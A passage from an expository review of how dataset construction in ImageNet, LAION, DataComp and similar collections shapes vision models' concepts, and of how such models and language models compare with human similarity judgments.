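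These re-annotations mostly covered validation images, while models learn from the training images. Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that the validation set would reveal any systematic problem because both sets came from the same procedure. That is plausible for weaknesses in how labels were validated, but the contents of a class can differ between the two sets, as they do for canoes and planetariums. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set. Determining how flaws in the training set affect a model's concepts requires controlled training experiments.

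## Rebuilding ImageNet from other sources, and how web-scale collections select images

Re-annotation can show that a picture has the wrong label, but not which pictures are missing. If every chair in ImageNet stood alone in a bright room, all the labels could be correct and a model would still learn from a narrow sample of chairs. Researchers look for such gaps by rebuilding the dataset with the same classes but new images, collected under a different rule, and comparing the two sets. Since the classes are the same, any difference must come from the source of the images or the rule that selected them.

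### ImageNetV2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to repeat ImageNet's construction process as closely as possible to find out whether years of tuning models on the same validation images had inflated the scores. They searched Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had done, for photographs uploaded in a similar period. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged each candidate in a copy of the original label validation task. The workers also judged some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both sets. For each class, the researchers picked ten new images whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the originals.

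Models did much worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old images, the gains on new images should have shrunk over time. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, although they could not explain why.

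They also built two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, changing only the rule for using the workers' votes.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

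The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets by hand. Two sets of correctly labelled pictures of the same classes can therefore differ by about 14 points in accuracy, as much as the whole range among the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. Models tend to misclassify the pictures that people accept less readily, but this similarity between models and people has limits. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, and tested people on the old and new images that models most often misclassified. People's average accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new images.

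### Noise in the selection frequencies

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment and the closest replica had 0.73, so the replica looked slightly easier, if anything. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder, because ten votes give only a noisy estimate of how often people in general would select an image.

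They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. It will have the same record as a rigged coin, but in future it will land heads only half the time. Similarly, the unfiltered Flickr pool contains many images that people accept only moderately often, and some of these will get eight votes out of ten by luck. An ImageNet image with the same eight votes has already passed an earlier filter, so its true acceptance rate is probably higher.

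A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and those in ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β), which lies somewhat higher. Engstrom and colleagues show that matching the images with n votes each produces a mixture:

n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution

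With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. About 29 percent of the replica would then have the frequencies of unfiltered Flickr images. More votes reduce this share but cannot bring it to zero.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image. The average frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, reversing the order found in the first experiment. Both figures were also higher than before, probably because the new study screened its workers. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, which also supported the explanation.

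The correction also lowered the slope of the line to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the original images still carried over to the new ones, but there was no longer clear evidence that they were larger there. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may come from differences between workers, since some people accept almost anything. Standards may also have shifted in the years between the two rounds of annotation. The original images had to satisfy both groups of workers, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later group.

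ImageNetV2 is therefore only weak evidence that models fail on new pictures of familiar classes, and better evidence that the annotators' threshold strongly affects which pictures represent a class. A model trained on ImageNet is trained mostly on pictures that people readily accepted.

### LAIONet

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) removed the annotators altogether. They took images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with their accompanying text, and used that text to decide whether an image belonged to one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

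Shirali and Hardt first selected 21 million images whose captions contained at least one word from a class's synset. But *puma*, which WordNet lists as another name for the cougar, usually means a brand on the web. They therefore also used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, to compare each caption with the synset's name and definition. They kept an image if CLIP's representations of the two texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. A higher threshold would have left many more classes without images. Finally, they removed images that fitted more than one class, were tagged as unsafe or showed the class's name in writing. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images from 915 classes.

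Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every class counted equally. They lost another 5 to 10 points when each class was weighted by its number of images, partly because the models did worse on more common objects. ImageNet gives each class roughly equal weight, which hides this weakness.

To explain the drop, Shirali and Hardt measured how similar the images in each class were to one another, using the cosine similarity of CLIP's image representations. LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the classes. The models recognised fewer images in the classes where LAIONet had more variety than ImageNet.

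To test whether the new images were harder to recognise or did not show the named object, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP as a classifier without training it on either dataset. They assigned each image to the class whose name and definition matched it best. CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differed by only 2 percent, which suggests that the objects are present and recognisable, and that the models trained on ImageNet have trouble with the variety of the new images.

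The control is not fully independent, because LAION's creators had already used CLIP to discard images that did not match their captions. Images that CLIP handles badly were therefore less likely to be in the pool. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP has a related advantage because it learned its text and image representations together. They also rebuilt LAIONet using MPNet, a text-only model, instead of CLIP to compare captions with definitions. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points, and more than 70 percent of the classes were more varied than in ImageNet. The main result therefore does not depend on using CLIP to compare the text, although the images still came from a pool that CLIP had filtered.

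### Selection by image and selection by text

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with two causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In both graphs, arrows lead from the class to an image and to a text. In LAIONet's graph, the decision to keep the image-text pair depends only on the text. ImageNet's graph also has an arrow from the image to the decision, because annotators looked at each image before accepting or rejecting it.

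Without that arrow, the decision provides no information about the image beyond what the text already provides:

P(image | text, kept) = P(image | text)

A short caption contains much less information than a picture, so a rule that selects images by caption alone has limited power to favour particular kinds of picture. Annotators can favour any visible property. This can cause selection bias, where the way images are chosen makes a dataset differ from the wider set of images it represents.

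Suppose a search for *whippet* returns 1,000 photographs. Half are stereotyped, showing the dog standing in profile on a lawn, and half show it curled up, running away or partly hidden. If annotators accept 90 percent of the stereotyped pictures and 50 percent of the others, they keep 450 and 250, so the stereotyped share rises to 64 percent even though nobody mislabelled an image. Shirali and Hardt suggest that search engines may also have taken the images' appearance into account. If an engine had first filtered an evenly split pool at the same rates, the final share would be 76 percent.

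A caption rule would leave the share at 50 percent only if both kinds of picture were equally likely to have "whippet" in the caption. Someone who photographs a whippet under a blanket might write "Sunday morning" instead. If captions named the breed in 90 percent of stereotyped pictures and 50 percent of the others, the caption rule would produce the same 64 percent share as the annotators did. Shirali and Hardt assume that, within a class, a caption's chance of passing does not depend on the picture. They support this by noting that they did not search for visual descriptions, though some WordNet definitions describe appearance, such as the one for tabby, which mentions a mottled coat.

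They tested the explanation in three ways. The strongest evidence comes from the ImageNetV2 test sets. If annotators reduce variety, a stricter selection threshold should reduce it more, and it did. The set with the lowest selection frequency was about as varied as LAIONet, and stricter selection made the sets more like ImageNet. All these images came from the same Flickr pool, so differences between websites cannot explain the trend. The criticism by Engstrom and colleagues does not affect this result much, because the comparison depends only on how the three sets rank by selection frequency, not on the exact frequencies.

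Another test used ImageNet-Captions, which restores the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. If text alone had determined the selection, each image's text should match its class. Most texts matched well, but a sizeable minority matched poorly. For these, at least 5 percent of the other synsets were on average a better match, so something besides the text probably put the images in their classes. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that the restored texts may lack information that the search engines had at the time.

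Finally, they searched LAION for the caption most similar to each of these Flickr texts. If only text mattered, the images found this way should have been about as varied as ImageNet's, but in almost 70 percent of classes they were significantly more varied. The extra variety could, however, come partly from the source rather than from the lack of annotators. Web pages contain drawings, advertisements and product pictures that are rarer on Flickr, and ImageNet's instructions told workers to avoid drawings and paintings.

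Together, the tests are good evidence that annotators narrowed ImageNet's classes, but they don't establish how much of the difference from LAIONet the annotators caused. They also give some reason to doubt that an unrepresentative dataset must lead a model away from human concepts. People probably accept a picture more readily when it shows a typical example from a familiar angle, though none of these studies compared selection frequency with typicality ratings. If so, ImageNet reflects what people consider a good example, even though it is a poor sample of what they see.

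### Filtering by a model's score

Most large training collections now consist of images paired with text from the web. This avoids several of ImageNet's problems. Nobody has to choose a thousand classes or force each picture into just one of them, and a caption can mention both the soldier and the *pickelhaube*. Common objects can appear more often than rare ones. Annotators do not have to approve every image, which would be impossible for billions of images.

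However, much web text has little to do with the image beside it, so these collections need another filter. LAION-400M includes only pairs whose CLIP image and text representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Selection therefore depends on the image again, through CLIP's score instead of an annotator's vote. The same is true of LAIONet, because its images had already passed this filter. If CLIP gives higher scores to typical pictures, as seems likely, LAIONet understates the variety of pictures on the web, and an unfiltered collection would differ from ImageNet even more.

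DataComp, a collection of about a billion image-caption pairs, has a closer connection to ImageNet. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) report in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that its creators kept images that matched their captions in CLIP's representation and resembled ImageNet images in content. Zeng and colleagues found fewer different objects per image in DataComp than in two other web collections. They suggest that the second filter may be one reason, since ImageNet images tend to centre on one object. They also suggest that the caption filter favours images containing writing. A model trained on DataComp may therefore learn from images chosen for resembling ImageNet, even if it never receives an ImageNet label.

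Self-supervised models learn from images without labels or captions. This avoids wrong labels and awkward class boundaries, but the selection of images can still limit which distinctions a model learns. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned from LVD-142M, which Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) describe in *What Are We Really Measuring?* as a carefully curated set of 142 million web images designed to cover a wide range of objects and scenes. They caution that DINOv2's representation may miss distinctions that are rare in this collection.

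### Guessing which collection an image came from

If image datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, it should be impossible to tell which one an image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a task called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier to identify the source of images from 12 datasets, including ImageNet, and it did much better than chance. Differences in subject matter were only part of the reason, because the datasets also differed within a single category. On cropped pictures of cars from five of the datasets, a classifier was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Torralba and Efros also trained models to recognise cars and people in one dataset and tested them on others. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the resulting loss of performance as large.

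Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the source test with much larger collections. In their main comparison, they trained a network on a million images each from the Flickr collection YFCC, the web collection CC and DataComp. The network identified the source of new images with 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. As a check, they divided YFCC at random into three sets, and accuracy on new images fell to chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent on the main comparison.

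Researchers dispute what the network detected that people did not. Liu and He thought that invisible technical traces were not the main cause, because accuracy stayed above 75 percent when they blurred the images or added noise. Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them for training leaves subtle patterns that can survive blurring and noise. Networks could still tell the collections apart when Saleknia and Sabokrou used computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. When they grouped real images by DINOv2 representation, the groups matched the collections little better than chance.

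There is good evidence that the collections also differ in content. Zeng and colleagues had a model describe each image in a sentence, then trained a second model to identify the image's collection from that sentence alone. The second model was right 63.8 percent of the time, even though a description is unlikely to preserve traces of resizing. With only a list of which ImageNet objects appeared in each image, accuracy was still 52.0 percent.

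The near-chance result from grouping is compatible with this. Suppose 60 percent of one collection and 40 percent of another show outdoor scenes. Sorting the images into outdoor and indoor groups would identify the right collection only 60 percent of the time, even though the first collection has proportionally 50 percent more outdoor scenes than the second. The collections do differ in content, though probably by less than the 84.7 percent suggests.

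The kinds of images in a collection affect which concepts a model could learn. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and more different objects per picture. CC has more indoor scenes and household items, and DataComp has many logos, other graphics and products on plain backgrounds. A mug in DataComp is thus more likely to be shown alone, for sale, than on a cluttered desk. Replacing ImageNet's annotators with web filters therefore does not make the pictures more like daily life in every respect.

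Liu and He's network was least accurate at telling apart images from CC, DataComp and LAION, identifying the source correctly 62.8 percent of the time. DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and both filter images with CLIP, so they probably share many biases. Agreement between models trained on these two collections is therefore weak evidence that either model has learned categories independently of its dataset.

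The technical traces can also affect categories if they occur more often with some kinds of object than others. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) investigates this for JPEG compression traces in large general-purpose training sets. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that reduces errors, and networks tend to learn simple ones. If most product photographs had been compressed one way and most holiday photographs another, a model could use the difference to help separate mugs from beaches. People would not notice such a cue, and correcting the labels would not remove it.

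### Where the photographs come from

Web-scale collection also does little to correct geographic skew. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) reports that the full YFCC collection of about 100 million photos and videos is biased toward the United States and that some users contributed far more than others. Later filters can add to the skew. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that CLIP's developers selected 15 million YFCC images by requiring a title in natural language or a description in English. A photograph described only in Portuguese would fail the description test. ImageNet's creators, by contrast, translated their searches into several languages.

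Houses, breakfasts and weddings vary in appearance between countries much more than zebras do. A model trained on such a collection could therefore match the concepts of Americans better than those of people elsewhere, and a comparison with mostly American participants would miss the difference. The figures on where photographs come from do not measure the size of this effect. Measuring it would require people in several countries to judge the similarity of the same images.

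## Comparing existing models with human similarity judgments

Audits and reconstructions show how a collection of photographs differs from the visible world, but not whether a model trained on that collection compares objects differently from a person. Many trained networks are free to download, and they learned from different collections by different methods. The easiest way to look for an effect of the dataset is therefore to test which of these networks match the same set of human judgments.

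### More than 70 networks on one test

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared more than 70 networks with the first set of THINGS odd-one-out judgments. Most had learned from ImageNet-1k, either with its labels or by self-supervision. Others had learned from the full ImageNet (often called ImageNet-21k), from image-caption pairs, or from JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion photographs in roughly 30,000 classes. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3 percent on this test, and the noise ceiling is 67.22 percent.

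ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.099), and some weaker classifiers agreed with people more often than stronger ones did. AlexNet classifies only 56.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly but agreed with people on 50.5 percent of triplets. A large vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, classifies 75.1 percent correctly but agreed with people on 37.0 percent of triplets, barely better than guessing.

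Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Architecture made little difference to how well the networks matched human judgments. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, trained in the same way on ImageNet, differ by seven points in ImageNet accuracy (73.6 and 80.8 percent) but by just over one in odd-one-out accuracy (50.4 and 51.7 percent). The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, also had no visible relation to how well it matched people.

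The training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, mattered much more. Several versions of ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored from 45.8 to 52.8 percent on the triplets. The lowest score came from label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others in equal shares. This may explain the low score, because when the image shows a whippet, the training target gives "greyhound" and "fire engine" the same probability. The highest score came from a version that compares images with classes by cosine similarity, which the odd-one-out test also uses to compare images with each other.

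Scores for self-supervised networks showed a similar spread. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47.3 and 47.9 percent. Both use a contrastive objective, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly and other photographs differently. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which are trained only to represent the copies similarly, scored about 42 percent, although their ImageNet accuracy was higher.

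Muttenthaler and colleagues also report that the last layer of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which gives scores for the thousand classes, matched human similarity judgments better than the layer before it, from which those scores are computed. The scores describe a picture by how much it resembles each class, such as "somewhat like a beagle, a little like a fox, not at all like a canoe." The classes seem to work as reference points, and a list of classes can be useful for that purpose even if a person would have chosen a different one.

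The same pattern appeared in two smaller datasets, of 118 and 144 images, where 20 people each had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. ImageNet accuracy again did not predict how well a model matched human judgments. The training objective and training data again mattered, while architecture and model size did not.

Training data had a less clear effect on the raw representations than this summary suggests. The network trained on JFT-3B scored 53.9 percent, but the largest vision transformer in the CLIP family scored 46.7 percent, below AlexNet. This may be partly because Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers for ImageNet classifiers but only one layer for image-text models. Larger datasets gave a consistent advantage only after the researchers adjusted the representations.

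### What a linear transformation recovers

A linear transformation multiplies a representation x by a square matrix W, so that every entry of the result is a weighted sum of the old entries. For each network, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the W that made people's choices most probable under the softmax rule, with a penalty to keep the weights small:

minimise over W: −(1/n) Σ log p(pair that people kept together) + λ‖W‖²

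where n is the number of triplets and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To stop W from simply memorising particular objects, they fitted it on triplets from two thirds of the 1,854 objects and tested it on triplets from the remaining third. Triplets that mixed the two groups had to go. Only about (2/3)³, or 30 percent, of all triplets were left for fitting and (1/3)³, or 4 percent, for testing, which still came to about 433,000 and 54,000.

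| Network | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet-1k with labels | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k with labels | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet-1k without labels | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k with labels | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k with labels | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web images with captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
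| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B with labels | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The transformation moves CLIP's match with human judgments from about 40 percent of the way between guessing and the ceiling to about 80 percent. It also improved the match on the two arrangement datasets, whose human judgments were not used to fit it, so it had captured something more general than how people respond in one task.

The toy space of dogs and cats illustrates such a gain. The outdoor dog at (1, 10) was closer to the outdoor cat at (−1, 10) than to the indoor dog at (1, −10), because the second number, which represents being outdoors, outweighed the first. A matrix that leaves the first number alone and multiplies the second by 0.01 moves the three animals to (1, 0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine similarity is now 0.98 between the two dogs and −0.98 between the outdoor dog and the cat. The transformation reduced the weight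 of a difference that people ignore, without adding any information about dogs.

Much of the structure behind human similarity judgments is therefore already in these networks, but their raw distances give it the wrong weight. However, a matrix for a representation with 1,000 entries contains a million weights, so it can also combine entries into features that the network itself never uses. Even the best transformed networks also remain about six points below the ceiling.

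The transformation narrowed the differences between training objectives, so the objective seems largely to affect the weighting. The differences between image collections remained. All the image-text networks and the JFT-3B network reached 60 to 61.5 percent, and no ImageNet-1k network in the published results came near that. The JFT-3B network learned from class labels, so captions are not necessary for a good match. The image-text collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images but gave similar results, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that further growth would close the gap.

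Two results weaken the case that ImageNet's class list causes most of the mismatch between models and people. First, SimCLR was trained without ImageNet's labels, yet after transformation it matched people only as well as the ResNet-50 that learned all thousand classes. If the classes caused most of the mismatch, leaving them out should have helped more. (Leaving out labels can also do harm, and Barlow Twins reached only 50.5 percent, so the two effects might cancel out in SimCLR.) Second, networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection built partly to bring networks closer to human perception than ImageNet does, matched people less well than the same architectures trained on ImageNet, so designing a collection around human categories does not guarantee a closer match. After transformation, AlexNet scored 51.3 percent when trained on EcoSet and 53.8 percent when trained on ImageNet.

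### Food and animals, sports and royalty

An average over all triplets can hide which concepts a network represents very well or badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues separated these concepts with VICE, a statistical model that places objects on 45 dimensions fitted directly to people's answers. VICE predicts about 64 percent of the answers, but it doesn't use images and can't handle objects outside its training set. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which made 100 percent the highest achievable score, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects.

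Networks did well on dimensions related to food and animals and badly on those related to sports and royalty, especially when trained on ImageNet. Royalty is hard because a crown, a throne and a sceptre have little in common visually, and people connect them through knowledge of what kings and queens do. Sports equipment poses the same problem, since a shuttlecock looks nothing like a hockey stick. The image-text networks and the JFT-3B network did much better on sports than the others. Captions could supply the missing connection, but the JFT-3B network was trained without them, so a sufficiently broad set of labelled pictures seems able to supply it too.

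The ranking of networks varied by dimension. For vehicles, image-text networks had some of the worst raw distances, and ImageNet networks trained with cosine similarity had the best. For one of the animal dimensions, ImageNet networks were clearly the worst, even though ImageNet-1k contains many animals. Their training may explain this. It penalizes confusing a whippet with a greyhound, which favors representations that separate similar animals, whereas a person picking the odd one out from a whippet, a greyhound and a canoe only needs to notice that two of them are dogs.

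The difference between training datasets was largest on triplets for which VICE predicted near-unanimous human answers. ImageNet networks still made many errors on these triplets, while the image-text and JFT-3B networks made almost none. The latter networks' remaining errors must therefore come mostly from triplets on which people disagree to some extent.

### Learning a new category from examples

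Besides judging similarity, people use concepts to extend a category to new cases after seeing a few examples, and a model could do well on one task and badly on the other. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested 86 models on learning.

In their category task, 91 people saw THINGS pictures one at a time and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each object as a gift. They received feedback after each of 120 trials and never saw a picture twice. The hidden rule depended on one of three dimensions from the human similarity judgments, which were how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures in each of 60 trials, and the same dimensions determined the reward.

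For each trial, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to a network's representations of the pictures from earlier trials and had it predict the answer for the current one. They then asked how well these predictions explained what people chose, including their mistakes. The measure was McFadden's R²,

R² = 1 − (negative log-likelihood of the choices under the model / the same under random choice)

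which is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty.

All but one of the 86 models predicted people's choices better than chance, and CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. Several of them predicted choices better than the dimension that defined the correct answers. That dimension is an average over thousands of people, and someone learning the rule from feedback may form a slightly different idea of what counts as metallic. CLIP's representations apparently led to some of the same differences, and in some trials CLIP and the participants made the same error.

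CLIP can do well in the learning test despite its weak raw score on the triplets because the test fits new weights to each representation before comparing it with people, much as the linear transformation does. The test therefore measures what a representation contains more than how its distances are weighted. Across models, performance in the learning tasks correlated at 0.54 with raw odd-one-out accuracy and at 0.61 with accuracy after transformation.

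CLIP models had also been trained on far more images than most of the others. To separate the effects of objective and data, Demircan and colleagues used a family of networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million YFCC images with three objectives. Networks trained with CLIP's objective always predicted human choices better than those trained with SimCLR's, and networks trained with a combination of the two did best. The images alone therefore do not explain CLIP's advantage. Demircan and colleagues do not credit the objective with all of it, because captions give a network information about an image that a second, altered copy of the image does not.

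The test favors models that match the THINGS similarity judgments, because every hidden rule was linear and came from those judgments. Agreement with other measures was weaker. The correlation was 0.35 with an independent set of similarity ratings and −0.48 with a dataset of the image regions people consider important for recognition. A model can evidently become more like people in one respect and less like them in another.

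### Different reasons for the same choice

Correlation and accuracy scores measure how much a model's similarity judgments differ from people's, but not in what way. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* examines these differences by giving a network the odd-one-out task. The researchers computed the choices of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, for 20 million random triplets of THINGS pictures. They then fitted dimensions to these choices with the method they used for 4.7 million human answers, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

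Two experts who did not know whether a dimension came from people or the network looked at its highest-scoring pictures and judged whether it was visual (round, green, stringy), semantic (food, technology) or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while a much larger share of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP but did not disappear, even though CLIP is trained with captions, which mostly describe what things are.

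The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55, a moderate match. Some dimensions looked nearly the same in both, and the best pair correlated at 0.80, but even good matches differed. People's animal dimension was high for animals and little else, while the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. Photographs of animals behind bars would teach a network this association, but the study did not trace it to the training images.

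To see which dimensions mattered for particular choices, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people picked the same object for different reasons. For example, people might pick an object because it is the only one that is not food, while the network picks it because it is the only one that is not round. These matches still raise odd-one-out accuracy, so the measure can overstate how similar the network's concepts are to people's.

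ImageNet may not be the cause of the visual bias. The participants had handled objects all their lives, and the attributes that members of a broad category share often concern function, as Rosch and colleagues found with tools and furniture. The study also notes that people might rely on visual features to recognise an object quickly, and draw on their knowledge about it only when they deliberately compare it with others. The odd-one-out task would then measure something beyond vision in people that a pure image classifier could not learn from any set of pictures.

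### Asking a language model

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what objects are for, so they offer a way to test that idea. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave 4.7 million triplets each to GPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the pictures. They reduced each model's answers to 66 dimensions and compared these dimensions with the human ones.

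GPT-3.5, Gemini and people shared many dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. Each set of dimensions also reflected broad categories. When the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average, they were right for 83.4 percent of objects using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3 percent using Gemini's and 87.1 percent using people's.

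Compared with people, the two language models gave appearance too little weight, whereas VGG-16 gave it too much, so the models do not share a single bias. Du and colleagues found dimensions for *white*, *red*, *black*, *tubular* and *elliptical* in people but in neither language model. The language models had additional dimensions for narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. The difference from VGG-16 fits the hypothesis that training data shape what a model neglects, but the language models also differ from VGG-16 in almost every other respect.

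In Du and colleagues' study, each set of dimensions predicted further answers from the same source with an accuracy of 56.7 percent for GPT-3.5, 63.4 percent for Gemini and 64.1 percent for people. These accuracies measure how orderly each source's answers are, so the close scores for Gemini and people don't show how often the two agree.

In the same study, a model's match with human judgments could depend heavily on how its similarities were measured. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures, Du and colleagues could compute similarities both from its answers and from the cosines between its internal representations. The answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70 and the cosines at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which works with text alone, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. As with the linear transformation, a poor match in raw distances did not mean that the model lacked the knowledge.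 Asking Qwen2-VL a question may bring forward the features that matter for comparing objects, roughly as W does for CLIP.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 date from 2023 or earlier and have long been superseded, so these results are better evidence about learning from text and images in general than about any current system.

### The convergence hypothesis

If image-text collections of very different sizes lead to about the same score, perhaps the details of a collection stop mattering once it is big enough. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder version of this claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it, pictures, texts and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality. A model that predicts any of them well enough has to capture the regularities of that reality, so capable models should come to represent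 it in the same way regardless of their architecture, task or type of data. If so, ImageNet's odd classes would be a problem only for weak models.

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from counting shared neighbours. For each image, researchers list the k closest images in model A and the k closest in model B, then calculate the share that appears in both lists. If k is 5 and both lists for a whippet include a greyhound, a saluki and a borzoi but differ in the other two images, the whippet's score is 0.6. The average score over all images is the overlap between the models. With captioned pictures, the same method can compare an image model with a language model, using the neighbours of each caption. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rises as models become more capable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly reports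 that the representations of large language models move towards a shared structure that also predicts human judgments, without any training on pictures.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what the models converge to. Others doubt the measurements. The most influential correction came from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and is summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to content. For example, deeper networks have more layers, so comparing every pair of layers and keeping the best score gives more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which item went with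 which representation and recalculating the scores. After they corrected for it, measures that compare overall similarities hardly rose with model size, but neighbour overlap still did. This means that larger models agree more on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. They also argue that neighbour overlap is a weak criterion and that the original hypothesis claims considerably more than its evidence supports.

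Two models can agree that greyhounds and salukis are a whippet's nearest neighbours while one places dogs near cats and the other places them near sofas. Odd-one-out triplets mostly test these relations between broader categories. In a random triplet from 1,854 objects, the chance that any object is among another's ten nearest neighbours is at most about 3 percent. Agreement on nearest neighbours, the best-supported kind of convergence, therefore has little bearing on how models compare a cat, a table and a candelabra.

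*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real convergence would not establish a single reality behind it, because models may share accidental correlations. This is a practical worry for models trained on web collections such as LAION and DataComp, which probably share many biases. Models may also agree with one another without agreeing with people. The image-text networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues transformed all had nearly the same scores afterward, several points below the human ceiling.

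### What 162 models have in common

The studies of convergence mostly measure how much models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined what the models share. They showed 22,248 THINGS pictures to 162 vision models and reduced each model's table of similarities to 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100. They measured a dimension's universality as its average squared cosine with its counterpart in each other model, corrected so that 0 meant a match no better than chance and 1 a perfect match.

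Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so convergence is far from complete. The dimensions that models shared most were mostly ones that people could interpret. Online workers looked at the top pictures for about a thousand of the dimensions. They found no interpretable theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent had a theme that was at least partly semantic, such as animals or food.

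Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half matched human choices on 42 percent of triplets and the less universal half on 37 percent. Some evidence suggests that the connection is causal. Other researchers had further trained versions of nine of the models on human similarity judgments, and this raised universality in eight of them.

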